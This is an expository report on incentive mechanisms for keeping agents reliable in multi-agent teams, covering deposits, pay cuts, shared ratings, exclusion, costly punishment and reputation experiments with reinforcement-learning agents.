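An agent that has no money, or that disappears after defaulting, cannot pay a fee. A team can guard against this by requiring a deposit in advance, which the agent forfeits if it defaults. If the agent would gain 180 by defaulting, a deposit of more than 180 makes defaulting unprofitable, even if the agent is in its last week or plans to return under a new name.

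The deposit replaces the premium that a team must otherwise pay to keep agents honest when they can easily find other work. With a δ of 0.9, that premium was 20 a week for a gain of 180. If an agent with the same δ deposits 180, getting it back a week later is worth only 162 to the agent, so it loses 18 for every week that the team holds the money. A premium of 20 paid a week later is also worth 18 to the agent, so the deposit moves the same cost from the team to the agent. Paying interest on the deposit or returning it as soon as a task is finished can reduce that cost.

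Deposits are hardest on agents with many commitments and little money. An agent with ten open tasks and a deposit of 180 for each has 1,800 it cannot spend. Honest agents also lose deposits when they fail for reasons they cannot control. If this happens in 5 percent of an agent's tasks, a deposit of 180 costs it 9 per task on average, nearly a fifth of the pay for a task worth 50.

Payment by result avoids the need for a deposit, because the agent receives nothing until it has finished. By itself, it does little to stop agents from leaving for better offers. SPIRE's agents already worked on these terms, and an agent that dropped the backup lost its pay of 50 but gained far more from the search. Payment by result has more effect on long jobs. An agent that leaves a ten-hour job after nine hours gives up 50 if it is paid 50 an hour, but 500 if it is paid the full amount at the end.

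An agent paid at the end risks the client refusing to pay. In escrow, a third party takes the money at the start and releases it when the work is done. This protects the agent from a dishonest client and the client from paying for nothing. Escrow does not make defaulting more expensive unless the agent also puts in a deposit. The third party can then hold both sums, so neither side profits by inventing a default.

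CT-Bench includes a simple version of payment by result. Before the game, a player can promise the other up to 20 of its points, which the program transfers at the end only if the promising player reaches the goal. On some boards only one player can finish alone, so the other can offer part of its eventual score in exchange for the chips it needs. The arrangement works because the program holds the scores and records who has reached the goal, so it acts as an escrow agent with perfect information. Neither this experiment nor the one by Christoffersen and colleagues required agents to put up a deposit before they started.

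### Choosing between a fee and a pay cut

Fees and deposits work between strangers, but only if someone can establish that an agent defaulted. This is easy in leveled commitment contracts, because an agent that leaves says so and pays. But if an agent runs a careless backup and claims to have finished, the client must convince whoever holds the deposit that the agent defaulted. A team that cuts pay also needs an accurate record, but it can act on its own judgment, and a single mistake matters less because the agent's later good behavior outweighs it.

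A pay cut does not require the agent to have savings, since the money comes out of what it would have earned. But it works only if the agent stays long enough to lose that income. Wyse and colleagues doubt that AI agents do, because owners can start and stop them whenever they like, so the agents may never build a stable reputation. An owner that stays in business could still keep the agent's record and bear the lost income.

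A team can also combine a deposit with the threat of a pay cut. For the agent with a δ of 0.9, the threat of the ten-week pay cut is worth the full 234 as long as at least ten weeks remain. With five weeks left it is worth 147, and with one week left it is worth 36. To keep the total at 234, the team would need a deposit of 87 at five weeks, 198 at one week and 234 for the final task. It could build up the deposit by holding back part of the agent's pay as the end approaches, so the agent would not need the money at the start.

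## Shared ratings, exclusion and peer punishment

Fees, deposits and pay cuts require someone who controls an agent's money. Where nobody does, agents can share ratings and help only those with good ones, refuse to work at all with an agent that breaks commitments, or pay to have it fined.

### One point up, one point down

The simplest shared rating is the image score, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. When two agents meet, the first can give up a little of its payoff to raise the second's by more. The first agent's score rises by one if it helps and falls by one if it refuses. All agents can see the scores, and each helps only those whose score is high enough. An agent that helps therefore recovers what it gave up through later help from other agents, which theorists call indirect reciprocity.

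An image score sums up an agent's past conduct in one number, as SPIRE's reputation scores do. An agent with a low image score loses income because its peers individually decide not to help it, not because anyone cuts its pay. It can raise its score by helping others, whereas a SPIRE score recovers only as old defaults fade.

People take such scores into account. Milinski describes an experiment he ran with Claus Wedekind, in which 80 Swiss students played in groups of ten under pseudonyms. Giving cost a student 2 francs and brought the receiver 4, and the students knew receivers could never repay them directly. Before deciding whether to give, they saw every choice the receiver had made as a giver. In seven of the eight groups, the receivers who got money had higher average scores than those who got nothing.

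### When an agent is right to refuse

Image scoring penalizes every refusal, even when the agent refused never helps anyone. Suppose an agent with a score of 2 meets three such agents in a row. If it refuses all three, its score falls to −1 and its peers may stop helping it. If it helps all three, its score rises to 5, but agents that never help keep receiving help.

More generally, an agent that helps only partners with good scores gains an average of 1 − 2d points per meeting, where d is the share of partners with bad scores. If 30 percent have bad scores, it gains 0.4 points per meeting, while an agent that helps everyone gains 1. If 60 percent do, it loses 0.2 points per meeting, so its score keeps falling.

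To avoid this, a rating rule has to consider whom the agent refused. Under the economist Robert Sugden's standing rule, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone who is also in good standing. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes one of several variants, called "Staying", which leaves an agent's rating unchanged whenever its partner has a bad one. The table shows the agent's new rating under four rules, in a simple version with only good and bad ratings.

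| What the agent does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad partner | good | good | bad | unchanged |
| Refuses a bad partner | bad | good | good | unchanged |

A rule assigns a good or bad rating in each of these four situations, so there are 16 possible rules. *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (Xu, García and Handfield, 2019) reports that earlier simulations found only two that enable cooperation, simple standing and stern judging. Both give a good rating to an agent that refuses to cooperate with a partner rated bad.

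People nevertheless seem to use image scoring, the cruder rule. In another experiment that Milinski describes, the researchers added a seventh player to each group of six and secretly told that player to refuse every request. The others had good reason not to help this player, but over 16 rounds, people penalized those who refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts.

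Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know the standing of the person who asked for help. That may depend on whether this person's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on. Missing one interaction can therefore prevent the observer from judging correctly. An image score of 15, by contrast, stays positive even if the observer has missed a few interactions.

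A central scheduler with a complete record could apply a standing rule without this difficulty. SPIRE does not need such a rule, because agents make their commitments to the whole team and each task takes only one agent. If tasks took two, an agent that withdrew from a joint backup because its partner often defaults would receive the same mark as one that left for a better offer. Under stern judging, any agent with an unreliable partner could instead improve its record by leaving for a better offer. A team could avoid both problems by letting agents object to a partner before they commit.

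A central scheduler also ensures that everyone uses the same rule. Xu and colleagues simulated agents that could choose their own rating rules and copy those of more successful agents. In small populations, cooperation reached at most 7 percent of its level under the best imposed rule, and with more than 50 agents it reached about 3 percent. Agents rarely made mistakes in rating one another, and help was worth five times what the helper gave up, so neither poor information nor too small a benefit from help explains the low cooperation.

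### Paying for honest reports

Shared ratings also depend on witnesses telling the truth. Jurca and Faltings, in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, list reasons they might not. Any report gives useful information to competitors. A good report about another agent makes the witness look worse by comparison and may increase demand for a partner the witness wants. A false bad report makes the witness look better and may reduce that demand.

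In one scheme, broker agents sell information about an agent's past conduct and buy new reports from those who have dealt with it. A broker pays for a report only if it matches the next report about the same agent. These payments use a separate currency, so an agent whose reports often fail to match eventually cannot afford to buy information.

The rule rewards honesty if agents tend to repeat what they did last time. Jurca and Faltings set up their simulation so that an agent that has just cooperated has an 88 percent chance of cooperating again, and one that has just defected has a 60 percent chance of defecting again. The table below assumes the next witness tells the truth.

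| What the witness saw | Chance of payment for a true report | Chance of payment for a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 88% | 12% |
| Defection | 60% | 40% |

Jurca and Faltings calculate that honesty remains the better choice for a witness, on average, as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. If a fifth of the next reports are false, for example, a true report of a defection earns the payment 56 percent of the time.

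In a test with 5,000 agents and ten brokers, the scheme eliminated about 40 percent of the interactions in which one of the agents defected. A tenth of the agents lied in every report, and another tenth lied in half of their reports. Both groups ran out of the special currency and lost access to the service.

However, the scheme works badly for agents that rarely default. Suppose an agent keeps 95 percent of its commitments, whatever it did last time. A witness that knows this and sees the agent default should expect the next report to be good, so it can earn the payment 95 percent of the time by lying and only 5 percent of the time by telling the truth. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment based on later reports solves this problem when an agent's conduct does not depend on its past actions. The problem would also arise under SPIRE's discount policy, where an agent that has just defaulted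 usually becomes more careful.

Witnesses can also earn the payment dishonestly if they all report good conduct every time, because their reports will then match. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that an agent can improve its record by getting a single partner to submit false reports of good conduct.

Signed records prevent strangers from filing reports. Before a deal, each agent signs two updated versions of its own record, one adding a good report and one adding a bad report. After the deal, its partner submits one of the two, and the broker accepts no others. The drawback is that an agent can take part in only one deal at a time.

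The damage from lies depends on what the liars report. *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, a companion paper by Jurca and Faltings, derives the rating that an agent eventually receives under three kinds of lying. The table applies its formulas to a reliable agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time and an unreliable one that cooperates 40 percent of the time.

| Conduct of witnesses | Rating of the reliable agent | Rating of the unreliable agent |
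|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 20% report the opposite of what they saw | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 20% always report defection | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 20% report at random | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The reliable agent stays ahead in every case, so lies like these would do less harm under SPIRE's ranking policy than under its discount policy. But these figures are for liars that treat everyone alike. Liars that target one competitor could also change the order.

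SPIRE's scheduler assigns the tasks and sees which ones agents drop, so it doesn't need witnesses or have to pay for honest reports. It also doesn't compete with the agents for work, so it gains nothing by damaging their records. It loses this advantage when it cannot check the work itself. If an agent does a backup carelessly, for example, the scheduler may learn of it only from another agent, who could have any of the motives that Jurca and Faltings list.

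### Refusing to work with an agent

A pay cut amounts to exclusion when it removes all of an agent's pay on every task. Peers can also exclude an agent without a central decision if each refuses to work with it.

The agent's potential earnings elsewhere determine how much harsher exclusion is. As in the earlier examples, the agent earns 100 a week and has a δ of 0.9. The table shows the largest gain from defaulting that each threat can outweigh, assuming the agent can work elsewhere during a ten-week penalty and then return with a clean record.

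| Weekly pay elsewhere | Pay cut to 60 for ten weeks | Exclusion for ten weeks | Permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 | 586 | 900 |
| 60 | 234 | 234 | 360 |
| 75 | 147 | 147 | 225 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Permanent exclusion is nearly four times as strong a threat as the pay cut if the agent has no other work. If it can earn 60 or more elsewhere, a ten-week exclusion adds nothing to the threat of the pay cut, because the agent would leave either way.

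Exclusion also makes mistakes more expensive. In the example of low payslips, reliable agents default in 5 percent of weeks. A team that permanently excluded agents after a single default would lose about 93 percent of its reliable agents within a year. Under SPIRE's discount policy, one covered default costs an agent with a clean record about 30 in total, while every week of exclusion would cost it about 1,750 in team pay. If a team isn't sure whether an agent defaulted, it can also make a small pay cut, but it can't partially exclude the agent.

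An excluded agent cannot show that it has improved, because it has no commitments to keep. It can return only if the team sets a time limit on the exclusion or gives it another trial. If the team judges agents only by tasks completed, exclusion is permanent, even if nobody intended it to be.

When a team excludes an agent, it also loses that agent's work. If the standard SPIRE team excluded ten of its 60 agents, it would have no replacements left. Under a pay cut, unreliable agents can still step in for their colleagues.

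### Choosing partners in simulations

Exclusion can still protect a market from agents that don't intend to keep their promises. In *Social Reputation*, Hahn, Fley and colleagues (2007) simulated a market of 90 providers and 30 customers, where 10 to 30 percent of the providers cheated. Agents offered tasks to the providers with the best reputations and stopped giving any to those they had identified as cheaters.

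Providers knew more of the cheaters when agents shared reputations. In runs where a tenth of the providers cheated and agents did not share reputations, 61 of the 90 providers knew fewer than a quarter of the cheaters after 100 rounds. When agents exchanged opinions, that number fell to 22. With a more public form of reputation, which the researchers call prestige, 74 providers knew more than three quarters of the cheaters. As fraud declined, the cheaters earned less, and more of them went bankrupt and left the market. The separate decisions of many agents reduced the cheaters' income as a pay cut would, although nobody set one.

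Hahn and colleagues handled lying witnesses without paying for reports. After dealing with a provider, an agent compared its experience with what each witness had told it, giving more weight to recent reports, and classified witnesses with a credibility below 0.3 as liars. When a fifth of the agents lied, this method eliminated false information under prestige but did not reduce the rate of lies when agents only exchanged opinions.

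Choosing partners by reputation helps much less if agents see only the results of joint work. Mariano and Correia, in *Partner Selection Using Reputation Information in n-player Cooperative Games*, simulated groups of three to eight agents, each of which could give up some of its payoff to provide a shared benefit. An agent knew its own payoff but not who had contributed. If the payoff was too low, the agent replaced the group, choosing new partners at random in one version and favoring those with whom it had earned more in the other.

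Mariano and Correia measured how long the population survived before dying out. Reputation made a statistically significant difference in only one of the combinations of group size and contribution cost they tested, groups of six with a high cost. Agents could drop bad groups with or without reputation, so the result suggests that reputation added little beyond that. Each member of a group received the same blame for a poor result, as in Klos and La Poutré's simulations.

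Some models let agents choose whom to help without any record of conduct. In one, each agent carries an arbitrary number, called a tag, and helps others whose tags are close to its own. This works until some agents, called cheaters, accept help and never give any. *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation* (Griffiths, 2008) reports that a network of 100 agents cooperated at a fairly stable rate without cheaters, but when cheaters made up 10 percent of the population, agents helped in fewer than 10 percent of meetings. Griffiths therefore added a form of image scoring in which each agent estimates how generous its neighbors are from their observed behavior.

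Small teams may not need shared ratings, because their members meet often enough to judge one another from experience. Phelps (2016) modeled both approaches in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* and found that, in groups of intermediate size, strategies that relied on an agent's own experience survived alongside those that relied on shared scores. As a group grows, any two agents meet less often and learn less about each other directly.

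### Punishment that costs the punisher

An agent saves money by refusing to help an unreliable agent, but may have to spend money to fine it. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) calls the refusal indirect punishment and the fine direct punishment.

Researchers usually study direct punishment in a public goods game. In a version Milinski describes, four players can each keep 1 euro or put it into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each gains 1 euro. If only one player refuses, that player gains 1.50 euros and the others gain 0.50 euros each.

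Now suppose that players can pay 1 euro to reduce another player's earnings by 3 euros. If one of the contributors fines the player who refused, that player loses 1.50 euros in the round and the punisher loses 0.50. The four players together lose 1 euro, although they would have broken even if nobody had contributed. The group gains from the fine only if it changes what players do in later rounds.

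In *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund reviews experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people played six rounds without punishment and six with it, in new groups each time. Average contributions began slightly above half of the players' money and then declined in the rounds without punishment, but began close to 60 percent and rose quickly to almost 100 percent in the rounds with it. Even so, average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment. Sigmund expects punishment to become rare once most players cooperate, which would leave the group better off in the long run.

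The same arithmetic applies to a team of agents. In the example of the backup and the search, an agent that defaults while a replacement is free gains 86. To take away the whole gain at the same rate of 3 for 1, its colleagues would have to spend about 29. Unlike a pay cut, which need not destroy any money, this punishment would reduce the total income of the twelve members from 86 to −29. The total would have been 50 if the agent had run the backup.

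Someone also has to spend the 29. Every member benefits if the agent keeps its commitments in future, so each would prefer a colleague to pay. An agent that keeps its own commitments but leaves punishment to others is called a second-order free rider. Sigmund explains that such agents do as well as the punishers when nobody defaults and better whenever somebody does, so they can spread until too few punishers remain to deter anyone. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but that costs money too, and Sigmund notes that experiments have found no evidence that people do this.

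In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people punished others even when they knew they would never meet them again. A software agent that considers only its income would not do this, because punishing is an expense, so its designer would have to make it punish. Milinski reports that people gain reputation by rewarding others and not by punishing them, even when the punishment is justified, so an agent may not gain a reputation that makes up for the expense.

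Punishment can also lead to revenge. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) gave players several chances to punish one another after each contribution decision. In the first stage, punishment mostly followed a norm of contributing everything, though it also depended on how much the punisher had contributed. Retaliation appeared in the later stages. A pay cut gives agents less reason to retaliate against one another, because a scheduler applies the same formula to everyone and no colleague chooses to impose it.

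### Combining punishment with reputation

People may not need to fine those who do not contribute if they can withhold help from them. Milinski and his colleagues tested this by alternating the public goods game with the helping game used to study image scoring. Players were in groups of six and kept the same pseudonyms in both games. Those who had not contributed received help less often in the next round, and contributions stayed high. When the researchers announced after round 16 that no more helping rounds would follow, players had no more help to lose, and contributions collapsed. A pay cut likewise deters an agent only while it has income left to lose.

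A related experiment gave each player two names, one that carried over into the helping game and one that did not. Players contributed much more under the name that carried over. They seem to have cooperated partly to build a reputation that would benefit them later.

The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes two experiments in which Bettina Rockenbach and Milinski asked whether reputation would replace punishment altogether. Students at the University of Erfurt played 20 rounds in groups of eight, choosing before each round which rules to play under. In one experiment, they could choose reputation alone or reputation with punishment, and in the other, punishment alone or neither.

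In both experiments, 70 percent of players at first chose the option without punishment. But where reputation was available, players increasingly moved to the groups that also had punishment. These groups punished about two thirds less than groups with punishment alone and made the highest contributions. They punished mainly free riders, and fined them more heavily.

This suggests that a team could use a mild penalty for most defaults and keep a severe one for the worst offenders. But the evidence is indirect. Players chose their own groups, so those who preferred the combined rules may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players were also human, and may have reacted to disapproval as well as to losing money.

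### The designs side by side

The table compares these designs with a pay cut like SPIRE's. Its last column assumes that the scheduler can see every default for itself.

| | Shared ratings | Exclusion | Costly punishment | Pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Reports on each agent; standing rules also need its partners' records | Enough evidence for a yes-or-no decision | Who defaulted this time | A record of past defaults and a pay rule |
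| Who bears the cost | The agent, and whoever pays for honest reports | The agent, and the team that loses its work | The agent and the punishers | Mainly the agent; the team can keep the money |
| Speed | Gradual, as reports spread and the score falls | Immediate once peers refuse | Immediate | From the following week |
| Room for recovery | Good, because helping raises the score | Little without a time limit or a new trial | Full, unless the fine starts a feud | Good, because old defaults fade |
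| Harm from a false accusation | Small after a long good record, larger for a newcomer | Loss of all income from the team | One undeserved fine, and perhaps retaliation | Small for an agent with a clean record |
| Resistance to false reports | Weak against collusion, even with payments for honesty | No better than the reports behind it | Good if punishers saw the default themselves | Good, because the scheduler needs no witnesses |

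## Reputation and reward among learning agents and language-model agents

SPIRE's agents knew how their team set pay, so they could forecast what a default would cost them. Many newer agents instead learn by trial and error, as reinforcement-learning agents do, or decide by writing text in response to a prompt, as language-model agents do. Since 2021, several experiments have tested whether such agents cooperate when they have a reputation to protect. They often do, but usually because the researchers built a concern for reputation into them.

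### A training reward is not a wage

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that training is meant to increase. It can be the agent's income, but the designer can add anything else to it. If the designer subtracts 10 from the reward whenever the agent's reputation falls, the agent will learn to protect its reputation, even though nobody has lost any money. Under SPIRE's discount policy, the team withholds pay, which affects even an agent whose designer never thought about reputation.

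This difference matters most when agents have different owners, because a team can decide what it pays but not how other people train their agents. An owner who cares only about income has no reason to add a reputation term, and an agent trained without one can exploit agents trained with one.

A pay cut has a weakness too, because agents that learn only from their income, like those of Das and colleagues, estimate the cost of a default only roughly.

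### Agreeing on what a reputation means

An early experiment showed that a reputation system can fail even when its rules are good. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated ten agents that met in random pairs. Each could pay 1 to give its partner a larger benefit. Every agent had a label, 0 or 1, which the program updated by stern judging, under which an agent earns a good label by helping good partners and refusing bad ones. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that here meant keeping a running estimate of how much each action was worth for each partner label.

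Earlier models, in which agents copy successful peers, had predicted up to 75 percent cooperation when the benefit was 5. The learners cooperated barely more than under a useless rule that gave everyone a bad label. Even with a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

Anastassacos and colleagues point out that universal defection remains stable even under a good rating rule, because an agent gains nothing from a good label if the others ignore labels. At the start of training, all agents behave erratically, so a partner's label does little to predict its behavior, and refusing to help looks like the better choice.

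Agents that are willing to cooperate still have to agree on which label is the good one. They can do just as well by helping only partners labeled 0 as by helping only partners labeled 1. If everyone helped only partners labeled 0, then under stern judging everyone would keep that label and receive help. If the population is split, each camp helps its own members and refuses to help the other's. Some of the simulations produced this kind of split.

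They tried two remedies, with the benefit set to 5. One was to add fixed agents that always helped partners labeled 1. When these made up 20 percent of the population, the others reliably learned to cooperate. The other was to include in the training reward the payoff an agent would get from meeting a copy of itself. An agent that always refuses gets nothing from its copy, while one that helps gets 4. This raised cooperation to 75 percent at most, because the agents still did not always agree on the labels. When the two remedies were combined, cooperation reached at least 90 percent with fixed agents making up only 5 percent of the population.

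The problem became harder when the agents also had to assign the labels. After each meeting, a randomly chosen agent judged the two partners, and it earned nothing for judging well. Without help, the learners defected. When half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time. Adding the self-payoff raised this to 80 percent. In about three quarters of these runs, the agents came to label cooperation good and defection bad, as in image scoring.

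A team that cuts pay avoids both problems of agreement, because the scheduler decides what counts as a default and agents do not need to learn from their colleagues that more money is better than less.

### Cleaning the river

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared 120 trained agents with 120 people in Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone removes pollution from a river. Players were in groups of five and earned one point per apple. Cleaning took them away from the orchard, so each did best if the others cleaned. Players could recognize one another and see who had contributed in some rounds, but were largely indistinguishable in others.

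Each agent's training reward was its apples minus a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group average. The penalty was about 2.7 for each unit of cleaning below the average and 0.18 for each unit above it. The larger penalty represents the wish to avoid a worse reputation than one's peers, and the smaller one represents the wish not to be exploited.

Both the agents and the people cleaned more when players were identifiable, and their groups collected more apples. They also took turns in the river more often and were less likely to divide it into territories. Groups that took turns more did better. McKee and colleagues first found this pattern in the trained agents and then checked it against the human data.

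The human result is better evidence about reputation itself, because the players' scores included no added reputation term. But players could also spend 4 points to fine someone else 40. Free riders are easier to fine when others can recognize them, so people may have cleaned more partly because they feared fines.

### How LR2 ties reward to reputation

In these experiments, reputation affected reward only loosely or not at all. LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward) makes the link explicit. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 agents on a square grid, where each played with its four neighbors. In every round, an agent either cooperated with all four or defected against all four.

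Each agent has two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbors. The other rates each neighbor. The researchers did not give the agents a rule for rating, so they had to learn one. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play and receive their payoffs.
2. Each agent rates its neighbors from 0 to 1.
3. Each agent's reputation moves part of the way toward the average of its new ratings.
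4. The program adjusts each agent's payoff for its reputation and uses the result to train the first network.
5. The agents play again, and the program uses the outcome to train the rating network.

With what appears to be the standard setting, the adjustment in the fourth step is

training reward = payoff × (0.6 + 0.4 × reputation)

An agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full payoff, and one with a reputation of 0 learns from 60 percent of it. The formula looks much like the pay cut in SPIRE's discount policy, but it changes only the payoff the agent learns from, not the payoff it gets in the game. Because the formula multiplies the payoff, a bad reputation also makes a negative payoff count for less.

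The rating network learns from the difference between what the agent earns from one neighbor and its average from all four, and it is penalized for disagreeing with other agents' ratings of that neighbor. As printed, the formula sums these differences over all the neighbors, which always gives zero, so the program presumably applies each one separately. A moderate penalty for disagreement worked best. When agreement counted as much as payoffs, agents cooperated less, especially under strong temptation.

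By the end of training, agents gave defectors an average reputation below 0.1. They were slower to give good ratings, and cooperators' reputations averaged about 0.75 in the hardest game shown.

### Three games

Ren and colleagues tested LR2 in three games. In all of them, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so a player always gets more by defecting. In the Snowdrift Game, S is above 0, so a player facing a defector gets more by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, T is below 1, so a player facing a cooperator gets more by cooperating.

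The table shows how often agents cooperated after training. The middle group of agents could see reputations, but the program did not adjust their rewards.

| Game | T | S | No reputation | Reputation visible | Reputation visible and in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Snowdrift Game | 1.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
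| Snowdrift Game | 1.3 | 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.7 | −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

Letting agents see one another's reputations was almost enough in five of the six cases. The adjusted reward made a large difference only in the harder Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting was most tempting.

### What happens when temptation rises

Ren and colleagues write that LR2 agents keep cooperating even when temptation is very high, for example when T is 2. Their more detailed results suggest that this is not always true. With S at −0.33, cooperation fell from 82 percent to 15 percent as T rose from 1.30 to 1.37.

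The formula helps explain why such a small change matters. If cooperators have a reputation of 0.75 and defectors 0.05, a cooperator learns from 90 percent of its payoff and a defector from 62 percent. The table shows the resulting rewards for one round.

| Neighbors that cooperate | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting, T = 1.30 | Reward for defecting, T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.40 |
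| 3 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 1.70 |

An agent with one defecting neighbor does about equally well by cooperating or defecting at the lower temptation, but does better by defecting at the higher one. Cooperating is then the better choice only for agents surrounded by cooperators, so a group of cooperators loses members at its edges. In the simulations, cooperators did survive mainly in clusters.

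If T is 2, an agent that defects against four cooperators gets a reward of at least 4.8, even with the worst possible reputation, while an agent that cooperates gets at most 4. Defecting therefore earns more in a single round even with the adjusted reward, so agents would cooperate only if defecting led their neighbors to treat them worse later.

Cooperation also depended heavily on the size of the adjustment. When a bad reputation could lower the reward by up to half of the payoff, at least 92 percent of agents cooperated at all four temptation levels tested. When it could lower the reward by only 30 percent of the payoff, cooperation was 15 percent at the lowest temptation and zero at the two highest. Cooperation almost disappeared when agents had eight neighbors instead of four, but stayed between 65 and 97 percent when they had three.

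Learned ratings did not clearly improve on fixed rules. The researchers report that LR2 generally did better, particularly under stronger temptation, but their own figures are less favorable:

| Rating rule | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

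LR2 did about as well as image scoring, perhaps because its agents had learned to rate one another much as image scoring does. At the two highest levels of temptation, simple standing did better than both. Stern judging, which does well in theory, failed completely here, as it had for the simple learners of Anastassacos and colleagues.

Another test shows that cooperation can collapse when reputation affects only the training reward. The researchers replaced some of the LR2 agents with agents that put their game payoffs ahead of reputation. With 10 percent of the population replaced, cooperation at the lowest temptation fell from 82 to 35 percent. With 30 percent replaced, it was zero at every temptation. A bad reputation reduced these agents' payoffs only if their neighbors reacted to it, whereas a pay cut would have reduced them directly.

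### When reputation changes how agents learn

In two studies from 2026, reputation affected how agents learned. In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbors on a grid. An agent surrounded by neighbors with bad reputations learned from its own payoff. The better its neighbors' reputations, the more it learned from their average payoff.

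Defecting raises an agent's own payoff by b, the temptation in this model. Cooperating raises each neighbor's payoff by (1 + b)/4. If r is the average reputation of the neighbors, on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation brings a higher reward when

r > 4b / (1 + 5b)

The neighbors need an average reputation of about 0.27 when the temptation is 0.1, and about 0.54 when it is 0.42. In the simulations, the whole population could reach full cooperation up to a temptation of 0.42, but beyond that cooperation collapsed abruptly. At 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 percent cooperation and others with none, although only the random starting conditions differed. Near this point, cooperation sometimes recovered only after about 100,000 rounds, so a short trial could be misleading.

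As the agents in this model come to trust one another, they share more of their income, but only in the rewards they learn from. A defector still keeps everything it gains.

In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an agent's reputation determine how often it experiments by choosing an action at random. An agent whose reputation equaled the average in its neighborhood experimented in 2 percent of rounds. At the strongest setting, the published formula gives a rate of about 12 percent for an agent 50 points below that average on a 100-point scale, and 0.3 percent for one 50 points above it.

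How much a reputation rose or fell also depended on its current level. At a typical setting, cooperating added 3 points to a low reputation but 1 to a high one, while defecting took 3 points from a high reputation but 1 from a low one. Each of these changes increased cooperation, and together they increased it further. They also helped when reputation was not part of the training reward.

These results are relevant to the trap at the bottom of SPIRE's pay curve, where an agent gains little from a small improvement and may never try a larger one. An agent is more likely to discover that it can recover if it experiments more when its record is bad, and larger gains for its first good actions make that discovery easier. A team can build these gains into its scoring rule, but it can control how much an agent experiments only if it also builds the agent.

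Li and colleagues found that many agents can also keep defecting when reputation makes up a large part of their reward. With a reputation weight of 0.6 and a temptation to defect of 1.5, cooperation settled at around 60 percent, with badly rated defectors next to well-rated cooperators. A perfect reputation added 3.6 to an agent's reward every round, more than the 2.4 a defector could get from four cooperating neighbors. But a single defection lowered that 3.6 by only about 0.11, while it could gain the agent 0.8 immediately. Even if the loss recurred every round forever, an agent with the model's discount factor of 0.8 would value it at only 0.54 in total. When a score changes slowly, a learner can miss how much it loses by defecting repeatedly.

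### Gossip and the marked agent

Agents can also learn about others through gossip. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) tested how far gossip should spread. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. They formed opinions of the agents they observed, then averaged them with the opinions of nearby agents, averaged them with those of the whole population, or did no averaging. Each agent's training reward was its payoff plus its reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1.

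In one experiment, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma at tables of five, regrouped every round. They learned to defect without reputation but cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds with it. How far opinions spread made little difference.

The reward almost guarantees this outcome if agents look far enough ahead. Defecting always brings 1 more per round, but an agent with the best reputation gets 2 more per round than one with the worst. The experiment shows that the agents could find the better behavior once the training reward favored it. Wu suggests that gossip made little difference because each agent soon met most of the others. The program also calculated each agent's reputation reward by averaging the opinions of the whole population, even when the agents shared nothing.

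Gossip mattered more in Harvest, the game in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Ten agents could see only their surroundings and could fire a beam that removed another agent from play for a time. An agent received a bad mark from an observer in any of these cases:

- It took one of the last two apples the observer could see.
- It was in view when the observer could see no apples.
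- It fired at an agent in good standing.

An agent received a good mark if it stood next to one of the last two apples and left the apple alone. It received no mark for firing at an agent with a bad reputation.

A bad reputation therefore lowered an agent's training reward and let others fire at it without harming their own reputations. An agent that is out of play cannot collect apples, so the second effect is an actual loss of income. Among the reinforcement-learning experiments described here, this one comes closest to making reputation work through income.

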